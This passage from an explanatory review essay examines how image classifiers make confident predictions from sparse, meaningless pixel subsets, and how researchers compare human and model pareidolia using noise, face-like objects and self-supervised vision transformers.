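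Masking continues after the probability drops below 90% in round 4 because, in a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the probability can dip below the threshold and recover after further masking. *What made you do this?* proves that removing any single pixel from the resulting subset makes it insufficient. The proof doesn't rule out a smaller sufficient subset elsewhere in the image.

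Pixel E was evidence for a truck. The search removed it first, so the remaining four pixels looked more like a ship to the model than the whole image did.

The five-pixel search takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 evaluations of the network. A 32 × 32 image from CIFAR-10 takes about 525,000, and a 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph would take roughly 4 billion, so Carter and colleagues developed a faster version called Batched Gradient SIS. It gives each pixel a mask value, 0 for visible and 1 for masked, and computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to these values. It then masks the 100 pixels with the highest gradient values and repeats the process with new gradients, which takes about 900 rounds for a whole photograph.

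This would give the same order in the five-pixel image, because each pixel's contribution is fixed. In a real network, a gradient describes the effect of masking a pixel very slightly, which may differ from the effect of masking it completely. The program still runs the final subset through the network, so the subset is certain to reach the threshold, but it may contain more pixels than necessary.

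### What the classifiers accepted

Carter and colleagues applied the original search to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10: ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. The average subset that kept 99% confidence covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels. Temperature scaling increased this average to 2.9% for ResNet20, 3.5% for ResNet18 and 8.3% for VGG16. However, only 23 test images still reached 99% confidence on VGG16 after scaling, down from 9,048.

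They then kept only the 5% of each image's pixels, about 51, that backward selection masked last. ResNet20 classified 92.48% of these masked test images correctly, compared with 92.52% of the full images. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 9.98%, about chance for ten classes. The other two networks behaved the same way. All three were also more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images, by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. This can happen because backward selection discards the evidence for other classes first, as it did in the five-pixel image.

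Four volunteers looked at masked versions of 100 test images. They labelled 19.2% correctly when 5% of the pixels were visible, 40.0% when 30% were visible and 68.2% when 50% were visible. An earlier estimate put human accuracy on full CIFAR-10 images at about 94%. Carter and colleagues suggest that the volunteers beat chance on the sparsest images by using colour, since blue pixels may be sky and suggest an airplane, a ship or a bird.

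The comparison favours the networks, because the search selected pixels that kept a network's score high, and nobody searched for the 51 pixels that would help a person most. Even so, people who get only one image in five right are getting very little information from the pixels, while a network assigns 99% confidence to a class that people usually do not see in the same image.

For ImageNet, the team used the gradient-based search on Inception v3, a convolutional network with 77.2% accuracy. On average, 9.14% of the image was enough for 90% confidence. The share ranged by class from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. Many of the pixels lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza they traced the plate and the table, in one of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 sampled photographs, the pixels were concentrated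 along the borders.

The border result depends partly on the search. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient-based search selected many pixels at the edges, but the original search gave a different map. The original search clustered ResNet20's pixels along the bottom border because of how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels, and random tie-breaking moved the cluster towards the centre. Carter and colleagues reply that each map correctly shows sufficient pixels, since every subset passed the network's threshold. That is true, but an image can contain many sufficient subsets, and a map of those found by one search doesn't show which pixels the network used when given the whole photograph.

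The team also examined a network that other researchers had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. It too classified sparse pixel subsets that looked meaningless with at least 99% confidence. The evidence for this network consists of example images, and the accuracy comparisons do not include it. The images show that adversarial training alone does not prevent the problem, but not how much it helps.

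### A pattern in the photographs or a message from the selector

ResNet20's 92.48% accuracy on its selected pixels is weaker evidence about CIFAR-10 than it may seem, because the search kept pixels that preserved ResNet20's own prediction for each image. If the search always succeeds, accuracy on the masked images must equal accuracy on the full ones, whatever the pixels contain. There are more than 10^80 ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels, giving a search guided by the network's scores a lot of freedom.

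The pixel subsets transferred poorly to other networks. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of its own 5% subsets. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained on the same data from different random starting values, 29.2% for ResNet20, and 27.5% for VGG16. These three figures are above the 10% expected by chance, but they suggest that much of what the search found was specific to one network.

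Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on only the selected pixels of the training images and tested them on test images masked in the same way. They reasoned that if the pixels were just a quirk of the selecting network, a new network should not be able to learn a rule from them that works on unseen images. The new networks did almost as well as networks trained on full images, even when their design differed from the selecting network's. The researchers took this as proof that the pixel subsets are valid statistical patterns of the benchmark.

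The table gives the accuracy of each selecting network and of the new networks trained on its pixels.

| Network that selected the pixels | Selector on full images | Selector on its 5% subsets | New ResNet20 on the subsets | New ResNet18 on the subsets | New VGG16 on the subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
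| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

When a new network trains on pixels selected by another network, its accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected them. ResNet20 reaches 92.52% accuracy when trained on full images, but 94.88% when trained on the 5% of pixels selected by ResNet18. It probably didn't learn more about ships from a twentieth of each image than from the whole image. The gap is wider on blurred or otherwise corrupted test images, where ResNet20 scores 75.14% when trained on ResNet18's pixels and 69.44% when trained on full images. ResNet18 itself scores 75.08% on the corrupted images.

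The likely explanation is that the choice of pixels carries information. ResNet18 had access to the whole image during the search, and its prediction determined which pixels were kept. In the five-pixel example, a search for "ship" keeps A and B, while a search for "truck" would keep E. A new network trained on such images could reproduce ResNet18's answer by learning that a visible E means "truck", without using the colour of any pixel.

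In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) study this problem, which they call label leakage, in methods that highlight the important parts of an input. They note that retraining a model on masked inputs can reward methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed features. They also prove that a method with access to the true label can select features that predict it better than the complete input does. In one of their examples, a hospital note says a patient "denies chest pain". If the highlighting leaves out "denies", a readmission risk of 55% might appear to be 80%.

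Carter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran the search on the class the network predicted, not the true class, so that the selection could not add information about the true label of a misclassified image. Jethani and colleagues proved a theorem that supports this defence. A method that works from the image and the model's own prediction cannot, on average, make the true label more predictable than the whole image does.

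The theorem compares ideal predictors, though, and ResNet20 is not one. ResNet18's prediction is computed from the image, so it would give an ideal predictor no new information, but it can still help a weaker network. Jethani and colleagues also prove that selection based on the predicted class can leak that prediction by leaving out evidence against it. ResNet18's predictions are correct about 95% of the time, so a new network that only recovered them from the mask would also score about 95%.

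A more innocent explanation for the results in the table is that a good selector may remove distracting pixels, which would make a genuine pattern easier for a small network to learn. Both effects could be present, and the retraining test can't separate them. Jethani and colleagues recommend training a single evaluation model on randomly masked inputs, so that it can't adapt to one selector's masking patterns. Carter and colleagues did not report how a network trained this way scores on the selected pixels.

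Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image reached 50% to 54% accuracy. Leakage can't explain this result, because no network's predictions influenced which pixels were kept. It is therefore much better evidence that sparse pixels contain real statistical information than the 92% to 95% reached with selected pixels, though the accuracy is much lower.

On ImageNet the difference is smaller. Inception v3 reached 71.4% when trained and tested on the selected 10% of pixels, and 64.5% on a random 10%. The correct label was among its top five answers slightly more often with the random pixels (85.4%) than with the selected ones (83.7%). A random 10% of a 299 × 299 photograph is nearly 9,000 pixels spread evenly over the scene, about as many as in a 95 × 95 thumbnail, so the image may well be recognisable. The volunteers saw only CIFAR-10 images, so the study did not test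 whether the ImageNet pixels were meaningless to people.

### Masked images as unfamiliar inputs

Carter and colleagues describe their pixel subsets as unmodified, unlike adversarial examples and fooling images. The visible pixels keep their original values, but the masked image as a whole is artificial. A CIFAR-10 image with 95% of its pixels set to the average colour looks nothing like a training photograph, and a network's high confidence on it could have the same cause as its high confidence on noise.

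Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When they removed half of each image at random, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one picture of a flatworm, covered in black squares, as a crossword puzzle. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, most of the changed predictions had little to do with its content.

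This missingness bias affects the comparison with random pixels. An ordinary ResNet20 scored 9.98% on random 5% subsets, but a ResNet20 trained on such subsets scored 50.25%. The subsets therefore held useful information, and the ordinary network failed because it had not been trained on such images. On ImageNet, the same change in training raised Inception v3's score on random 10% subsets from 0.75% to 64.5%. So the gap between selected and random pixels in an ordinary network does not measure how much more information the selected pixels hold. Much of the gap may exist because the search found pixels that counteract the mask. The bias may also have lowered networks' scores on each other's pixels, which ranged from 25.8% to 29.2%.

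Jain and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches missing, which greatly reduced the bias. The second, neater remedy was to use a vision transformer, because patches can be left out of its input instead of painted black. A small transformer tested this way mostly kept its original answer, and when the answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. But a transformer can leave out only whole patches, not single pixels within them, so an experiment on scattered pixels still needs a filler value.

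Carter and colleagues ran their gradient-based search on a vision transformer with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and they show a meaningless subset of pixels that it classified with 90% confidence. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, used the same search and got results that undermine the interpretation of such examples. They took four random ImageNet photographs and five random labels: gibbon, black widow, common iguana, shovel and Australian terrier. For every pairing of photograph and label, the search found a subset of the photograph's pixels that the transformer assigned to that label with more than 90% confidence.

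The network labels the whole five-pixel image a ship. Pixels A and B alone give "ship" with 95.3% confidence, but pixel E alone gives "truck" with 97.1%, so E doesn't explain the network's original decision. Chefer and colleagues conclude that a subset of pixels can be sufficient for a confident classification without containing the pixels behind the original decision, and that searching for such a subset resembles an adversarial attack.

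Chefer and colleagues tested only 20 combinations and did not follow the original definition, which requires the whole image to reach the threshold for the class in question. They question the inference that, because certain pixels are sufficient for a classification, the network relies on them in ordinary photographs. Their test does not challenge the finding that a network reports an absent class when it is 90% sure of "gibbon" from scattered pixels of something else.

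### Rulers, textures and backgrounds

Researchers have used other methods to document cases of models relying on the wrong evidence in ordinary photographs. Carter and colleagues open with a skin-cancer classifier that scored well on its test images but had based its decisions on rulers. Dermatologists tend to put a ruler next to a mark they already suspect, so a ruler in the picture predicted cancer. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on the benchmark but fails where the correlation behind it no longer holds.

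Test accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut if the test images come from the same source as the training images, because the shortcut works on both. The ruler rule, for example, works on every new picture from the same clinics. Overfitting is easier to notice, because a model that has memorised its training pictures does worse on new ones.

Texture bias is another case. Work reviewed by Carter and colleagues suggests that convolutional networks rely more on local detail, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, than on the shape of the whole animal. Brendel and Bethge showed that models which add up evidence from small patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged, do surprisingly well on ImageNet. Unlike people, ordinary ImageNet networks can also classify pictures reduced to scrambled texture. These results fit Nguyen and colleagues' observation that a grid of buttons was enough to produce the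 label "remote control".

Carter and colleagues claim that the benchmark contains predictive patterns that correspond to nothing a person could name. This is a stronger claim than saying that a model relies on a ruler or a patch of fur, which a person can name and connect to the label. It brings their pixel subsets close to what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. The results on random pixels give the claim some support, though part of that accuracy may come from colour, which people can also use. The pizza's plate and the panda's bamboo are better understood as ordinary shortcuts, because anyone can see why they go with the label.

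Chefer and colleagues tested more directly whether such backgrounds matter. They used a method that estimates how relevant each region of an image was to a transformer's answer, and found cases where the background seemed to determine the answer. Transformers labelled a bus in the snow as a snowplow and a porcupine near the ocean as a sea lion. They then trained the transformers a little further on three images from each of 500 classes, with outlines of the objects. This training penalised relevance that fell on the background and rewarded relevance spread over the whole object.

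For one standard transformer, accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 81.5% to 80.3%. It rose from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet, which deliberately varies backgrounds and viewpoints, and from 16.0% to 24.1% on a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers. One would expect this pattern if the network had been using backgrounds that helped on ImageNet but were misleading elsewhere.

In the MIT EECS news article *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem", and the article suggests training on objects photographed against uninformative backgrounds. This would help with bamboo and plates, but less with a network's confidence on masked images if that confidence comes from the mask being unfamiliar.

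### Larger subsets and newer networks

Carter and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the problem, ensembling and input dropout, and judged each by whether it enlarged the sufficient subsets. They treated larger subsets as more meaningful because they had found that people's accuracy rises with the share of visible pixels. Ensembling averages the logits of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.17% for a single network, and its sufficient subsets were larger than those of any of the five alone. Input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing, also enlarged the subsets. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.5 percentage points but raised accuracy on corrupted ones from 69.4% to 75.5%.

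The gain on corrupted images is valuable in itself, but it is less clear that the larger subsets are more meaningful. A subset that an ensemble classifies confidently has to contain evidence for several networks with different quirks, so it will be larger even if all of that evidence is meaningless to people. A network trained with missing pixels has also had more exposure to masked images. Volunteers classified only 40% of the images correctly when 30% of the pixels were visible, so increasing the visible share from 3% to 6% would hardly make an image readable.

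On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold tested. This surprised the team because the networks were less confident on the misclassified images, which should have meant that fewer pixels could be removed before confidence fell below the threshold. They suggested that relying on sparse, meaningless evidence caused some of the errors.

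*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) found the opposite on ImageNet. It measured the smallest sets of pixels that preserve a model's top label, for 15 models that included vision transformers and EVA, a transformer family with versions of over a billion parameters. In all 15, the sets were larger for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. For the convolutional model ConvNext-V2 Large, they covered 12.2% of the image when the model was wrong and 7.5% when it was right.

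The two studies use different definitions of a sufficient subset of pixels. Kelly and colleagues only required the top label to stay the same, at any confidence, while Carter and colleagues required a fixed high probability and looked only at images that reached it. A misclassified image often has a close runner-up, so it may take more pixels to keep the wrong label on top. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but they mean that a small subset is not a reliable sign of an error.

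The search methods also differ. Kelly and colleagues used a program called ReX, which covers large blocks of the image in many combinations, subdivides the blocks that matter and ranks pixels by how often they appear in successful combinations. For Inception v3, ReX needed 23.9% of the image on average. Carter and colleagues needed 9.14%, even though their requirement of 90% confidence was stricter. Both searches are approximate, and the size of the "smallest" set depends heavily on whether the search uses blocks or scattered pixels.

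Kelly and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally needed less of the image to keep their label. The largest EVA model needed 5.4% on average and three ordinary vision transformers needed between 9.9% and 15.6%, compared with about 14% for ResNet networks and 23% to 25% for the Inception family. The researchers suggest that the very small pixel sets may indicate overfitting, but they also see a sensible answer on a mostly masked image as a sign that the model handles unfamiliar inputs well. They cite earlier work in which the sets found by ReX almost always overlapped with the object as people had outlined it, which makes a general reliance on image borders unlikely. They did not ask people to classify the pixels, so their measurements do not show that the pixels are meaningless.

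## Faces and shapes in noise: pareidolia in people and in models

People also see things that are not there. Pareidolia is the tendency to see a meaningful pattern, most often a face, in something random or ambiguous, such as a cloud, a coffee stain or an electrical outlet. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Seeing Faces in Things* that pareidolia is common in healthy adults and infants, and that rhesus macaques look longer at objects with an illusory face. Early writers took pareidolia for a symptom of psychosis.

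Several researchers now use the word "pareidolia" for neural networks too. If the comparison is sound, a network that reports an object in static may be doing something that human vision also does. Whether it is sound depends on what the experiments measure in people and in networks.

### How people see a letter in static

*A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* describes two competing explanations of illusory faces. One is that people look directly at something ambiguous and actively interpret it as a face. The other is that the brain's fast, oversensitive face detector sometimes makes mistakes. An advantage for the illusion in peripheral vision, where people see little detail, favours the second explanation.

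An electrical outlet has two slots and a hole arranged like eyes and a mouth, so seeing a face in one doesn't show how much of the face comes from the viewer. Pure noise is a stricter test. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people white noise, static in which each pixel's brightness is random and independent of its neighbours. The observers firmly believed they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. According to *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026), later studies, including *Seeing Jesus in toast* (Liu and colleagues, 2014), found that people led to expect faces or letters report them in about a third of pure-noise images.

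Gosselin and Schyns then used reverse correlation to work out what the observers had been looking for. The experimenter shows many noise images, records a yes or no for each, averages the "yes" images pixel by pixel, and subtracts the average of the "no" images. Pixels that don't influence the answers come out the same in both averages and cancel, while pixels whose brightness makes a "yes" more likely are slightly brighter in the "yes" average.

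For example, suppose an observer is looking for an S that covers 100 pixels in images of pure noise, where each pixel's brightness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The observer adds up the brightness of those 100 pixels, divides by 10, and says yes if the result is above 0.43. This happens for a third of the images. The average result for these "yes" images is 1.09, so each pixel of the S has an average brightness of about 0.11, while every pixel outside the S averages 0. Averaging 100 "yes" images leaves a random error of about 0.1 in each pixel, which hides the S. Averaging 10,000 reduces the error to about 0.01, and the S stands out.

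The "yes" images in this example match the observer's template slightly better than the others, even though they contain no S, so the answers depend on the pixels. The method also assumes the template stays in one place. If the observer accepted an S anywhere in the picture, the average would be a blur.

### Averaging the noise that a classifier accepts

A classifier can look at far more noise than a person can. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to networks, using a formula from psychology for experiments in which the noise may also contain a real signal:

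c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁)

Here n̄₁₂ is the average noise over trials in which the picture contained signal 1 and the observer answered 2, and the other terms are defined the same way. The result, c, is called a classification image. When the pictures contain only noise, the experimenter can average the noise for each answer without sorting trials by signal.

Borji and Lin gave a million white-noise images to a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. They then averaged the images the network had assigned to each digit. A person could easily read the averages for 0 to 7, and the digits had started to appear after 10,000 images. When they gave the averages to the network, it labelled every one correctly except the "8", which it called a 2.

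The network had labelled most of the noise "8". Borji and Lin suggest that this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. But networks don't always favour "8" when given noise. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested on noise gave "5" as its most common wrong answer and never gave "8". The most common label therefore depends on the network, the kind of noise, or both.

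Borji and Lin's other results cast doubt on their idea that the readable averages might mean convolutional networks extract features the way human vision does. On CIFAR-10, the averages from a convolutional network did not look like the classes. The researchers suggest this is because digits are centred and aligned while objects in photographs are not, which is the blurring problem again.

A readable average is also a poor guide to what the model uses. Borji and Lin tested each set of averages by assigning each test digit to the average it matched best. Matching to the network's digit-like averages classified 25.8% of the digits correctly. Averages from logistic regression, which gives each class a single weighted sum of the pixels, did not look like digits but raised this to 47.6%. Even these averages had lost much of the model's rule, since the regression's own weights scored 83.8% when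 used the same way.

The method barely worked on ImageNet networks. The researchers used a million noise images with faint structure, and the best set of averages, from ResNet152, classified 0.18% of photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance. ResNet152 never used 564 of its 1,000 labels on the noise, and three of the other networks each used only one or two labels. The test was harsh because the noise images were 32 pixels wide, while the networks had been trained on images 224 pixels wide. Still, it gives no evidence that a large classifier has one readable template per class.

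Unlike the evolved fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, these averages did not come from a search for noise that would get a high score. They also depend only on which label the model ranked first, whatever its confidence. Averaging only the noise that received high confidence did not noticeably change the pictures.

### Detectors and faces in objects

Hamilton's team built FacesInThings, a data set of about 5,000 photographs in which people see illusory faces, with a box around each face. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, for phrases such as "faces in things" and "accidental faces", and removed any picture with a real human or animal face. Annotators judged 31% of the illusory faces hard to spot, and thought about half were accidental rather than designed.

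The team then tested RetinaFace, a leading face detector trained on WIDER FACE, a benchmark with 393,703 human faces. They also trained it further on different kinds of face. They scored the detector by average precision, which combines the share of faces found with the share of detections that are correct, over all confidence thresholds. A perfect score is 100%. The two columns give results for versions of RetinaFace built on a smaller and a larger network.

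| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training on animals closes about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. That is true of the ResNet50 version, but the figure for MobileNet is closer to 30%. They suggest that people see faces in things partly because our ancestors needed to notice animals as well as other people, and so needed a detector that accepts a wide range of faces. The experiment shows that training on animals can make a network more prone to accept illusory faces, but it can't show that evolution did the same to people.

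The comparison with people is also one-sided, since the data set contains only pictures in which somebody saw a face. A detector might respond to other objects in which nobody sees a face, and these would never have been collected. The low scores show that RetinaFace doesn't tend to detect the illusory faces people see, but they don't measure how often it detects faces in other objects.

There is a similar gap between people and models when they look at clouds. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) cut 250 clouds out of 50 photographs of the sky and gave them to CLIP and to OneFormer, an object detector. Neither model found an animal in any of the clouds. People given a list of nine animals picked at least one in 46% of their responses.

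The researchers then used an image generator to push each cloud towards each animal, and predicted that people would see the animal if a small change was enough for OneFormer to recognise it. People saw 10.7% of the predicted animals and 5.7% of the others, so the predictions carried some information. After watching a short video in which the cloud morphed into the predicted animal and back, they saw 30.3% of the predicted animals in the original cloud. A hint had nearly tripled the rate without changing the cloud. (DeepDream's clouds full of animals are a different case, because there the procedure changes the picture itself.)

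### Does the answer "human" depend on the face?

CLIP's answers always depend on the labels it has to choose from, and so does its failure to find animals in clouds. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) studied this problem with FacesInThings in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*. They had six models classify each face-like region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Three of the models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, answer in text. Two are versions of CLIP. The last, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer that takes no text and assigns each region to the category whose annotated examples the region most resembles on average.

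The main comparison used 400 regions that annotators had read as something other than a human face. For each region, the researchers made three controls from the same photograph:

- a crop of the background with no annotated face in it;
- the region cut into an 8 × 8 grid of tiles and shuffled, which keeps the colours and local texture but breaks up the face;
- a patch filled with the region's average colour.

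Their measure, pareidolic selectivity, is the share of regions a model labels human minus the share of controls it labels human. A positive value means the model answers "human" more often when the face-like arrangement is present. The table gives the share of "human" answers when the prompt described the categories as kinds of face, such as "a human face" or "an animal face", and worded the "other" category as "none of the above".

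| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar figures in the first column but differ in selectivity. LLaVA-1.5 has a selectivity of 34 percentage points against shuffled tiles and 59 against plain colour, so its answer depends on the arrangement. Qwen2-VL has selectivities of −7.8 and −48.8. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the colour patches freely, it described a person every time, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description when given no image, a kind of failure that the next section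 covers. LLaVA-1.5 described the patches as walls, and SmolVLM called them solid colours.

SmolVLM rarely labels an illusory face human, but when it does, the face-like arrangement is nearly always present. It also labeled 93% of real faces human, so it doesn't simply avoid the label. Of the six models, it comes closest to the annotators in distinguishing illusory faces from real ones.

Both CLIP models called shuffled tiles human far more often than they did intact regions. ViT-B/32 also called the tiles human more often than it did photographs of real faces, which it called human 70.6% of the time. This is partly because CLIP has to choose the closest text, and no picture closely matches "none of the above". When the researchers gave four descriptions for each category, and described "other" in concrete terms such as "household objects without a face", ViT-B/32 called 36.2% of the intact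 regions human, 22.0% of the shuffled tiles and none of the colour patches.

Rewording the prompt also changed the other models' answers. Given the five category names without descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 called 11.0% of the regions and 12.0% of the colour patches human, so it no longer favoured the face-like regions. When told that the crop might contain a face-like pattern and that "human" included human-like patterns, it called 96.2% of the regions and every colour patch human. The wider category can explain the increase for the regions, but not for the colour patches, which contain no pattern.

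RetinaFace, by contrast, detected a face in only 1.1% of all labelled regions in the data set. YOLOv8, a general object detector, reported a person in 8.6%. But in the 400-region subset, it reported a person about as often in the backgrounds as in the regions, so its detections had little to do with the faces.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several of these models treat a face as human by default, probably because the captions they were trained on mostly use "face" for a person's face. This conclusion fits LLaVA-1.5, which called nearly half of the animal-like faces human. It is less convincing for Qwen2-VL, which calls things human whether or not there is a face.

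The shuffled control assumes that a system responding to faces will respond less when the parts are out of place. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* tested this in eight macaques by cutting pictures of face-like objects into quarters and rearranging them. The responses of the monkeys' face cells depended more on the parts than on their arrangement. A model that calls shuffled tiles human might therefore still be responding to something eye-like in one of the tiles. The plain colour patches contain nothing eye-like, so they are the reason to reject Qwen2-VL's answers as evidence that it sees a face.

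All six models are fairly small and openly available, and the largest of those that answer in text has about 7 billion parameters. The percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for the leading models of 2026. The test needs only a model's answers, so anyone could run it on the leading models too.

### A pattern that the features add to noise

Lin and colleagues use "pareidolic" to describe something that happens inside a network, before it gives an answer. They studied DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three generations of vision transformers trained without labels. These models compute a list of numbers, called features, for each patch of an image. Other programs use these features, for example to find which patches belong to the same object.

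Vision models' features can show spatial patterns even in white noise, where neighbouring patches are unrelated. The researchers found the directions in feature space along which the patches of a noise image differed most, and mapped each patch's position along each direction. The leading maps were smooth waves across the whole image in DINOv3, gradients and grid-like patterns in DINOv2, and only weak gradients in DINO. To decide which maps counted as coherent, the researchers used Moran's I, a statistic that is near 1 when neighbouring patches have similar values and near 0 when their values are unrelated.

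They also wanted to know how much of a model's response is the same for every noise image. Let R₁ to R₈ be the features of all the patches for eight different noise images, after subtracting each image's average over its patches. The pareidolia index is

κ = ⟨average of R₁ to R₄, average of R₅ to R₈⟩ / average of ‖Rᵢ‖²

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖Rᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Rᵢ. Suppose each response is a fixed pattern T plus a part that depends on the particular noise. The noise-dependent parts are unrelated in the two halves, so their products tend to cancel, and the numerator is close to ‖T‖². If ‖T‖² is three-quarters of a typical ‖Rᵢ‖², κ is about 0.75.

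The index was 0.20 to 0.24 for DINO, 0.65 to 0.78 for DINOv2 and 0.95 to 0.96 for DINOv3. So DINOv3 gives nearly the same response to every noise image.

The difference seems to come from training. DINO learns from an image-level loss, which makes its summaries of different crops of the same picture agree. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also have a patch-level loss, which trains the model to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Among 24 models from 11 families, the index was between 0.48 and 0.96 for those with a patch-level loss and between 0.08 and 0.24 for those without one.

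Those models differ in many other ways, so Lin and colleagues trained two small transformers that differed only in whether they had the patch-level loss. The transformer with the loss developed a strong pattern in its last layer within 10 passes through the data, and the other never did. Removing the loss from a model already trained with it also weakened the pattern. The researchers propose that predicting hidden patches rewards strong expectations about their contents, which show up when the input offers no evidence. The training experiments are good evidence that the loss matters, but they don't test this explanation.

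The pattern also affects ordinary photographs. In the mid-sized DINOv3 model, the coherent directions are 2% of all directions but account for 65% of the variation between patches, so a program that groups patches by similarity groups them largely by this pattern rather than by object. On one standard test, such a program drew a box that sufficiently overlapped a real object in 68.7% of photographs when it used DINO's features, 47.7% with DINOv2's and 42.5% with DINOv3's.

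The correction needs a single noise image and no training. It measures the variance of the features along each coherent direction, λ, and the median variance along the remaining directions, m. It then multiplies the features of every photograph along each coherent direction by √(m/λ), so features along a direction with 100 times the median variance shrink to a tenth of their size. This raised the score to 65.4% for DINOv2 and 68.1% for DINOv3, about level with DINO, using information about objects that was already in the features. Shrinking the same number of randomly chosen directions did not help, so the improvement depends on which directions are shrunk.

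Another experiment weakens the comparison with human pareidolia. The team added DINOv3's noise pattern to DINO's features, and object discovery fell to DINOv3's level. It fell just as far when they first shuffled the pattern across the patches, which removed the waves. The damage came from how much of the variation the pattern took up, not from its shape.

The index can be read more simply as a measure of how a patch's features depend on its position. The noise images have no content in common, so any pattern in a patch's features that repeats across them can depend only on where the patch is. Other researchers had already described position-dependent artefacts in these models. Lin and colleagues reply that removing the directions that predict a patch's position helps much less than their correction does. DINOv3 scores 56.0% with those directions removed and 68.1% with the correction. Their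 method is clearly the better repair, but a response that varies with position does not depict anything.

### Whether "pareidolia" is the right word

Someone who sees a face in an electrical outlet judges that it looks like a face but also that it isn't one. *Pareidolia in a Built Environment as a Complex Phenomenological Ambiguous Stimuli* describes a consensus that people experiencing pareidolia know that what they see is not real. Zhou and Firestone made the same distinction between looking like something and appearing to *be* it.

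A face detector can't report both that an outlet looks like a face and that it isn't one. Its single score measures how strongly it detects a face. Because the detector is meant to find real faces, a high score for the outlet would be a false alarm. A low score is correct, but it doesn't show whether the network detected the resemblance.

A forced choice has the same limitation. LLaVA-1.5 called 59% of the regions human and none of the colour patches, which is good evidence that the arrangement influenced its answers, at least with that wording. But "human" was the only way it could report a human-like face, so we can't tell from the answer whether it mistook the object for a person. The template in DINOv3 is even less like pareidolia, because the model reports nothing and the waves don't resemble any object.

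This contrast is less clear in noise experiments, where people may lack the insight that they have about outlets. Gosselin and Schyns's observers firmly believed that they saw an S. People who expect a face or a letter report one, much as LLaVA-1.5 answers "human" more often when the prompt mentions a face-like pattern. The observers' answers still depended on the pixels, because otherwise averaging the noise images could not have recovered an S. Qwen2-VL's descriptions of colour patches don't show even that dependence.

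It is also unclear how far illusory and real faces share the same brain mechanisms. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, treated this as an open question and studied it using electrodes inside people's brains. Similar internal activity in a model wouldn't show that the model can also distinguish an illusory face from a real one.

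A more direct test would be to ask a model whether a picture looks like a face and whether a person is present in it, then repeat both questions with the controls. Chen and colleagues report free descriptions only for colour patches, shuffled tiles, and blank or missing images. Descriptions of the intact regions could be more revealing, because a model could say that it sees an outlet that looks like a face.

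## Vision-language models that describe what is not there

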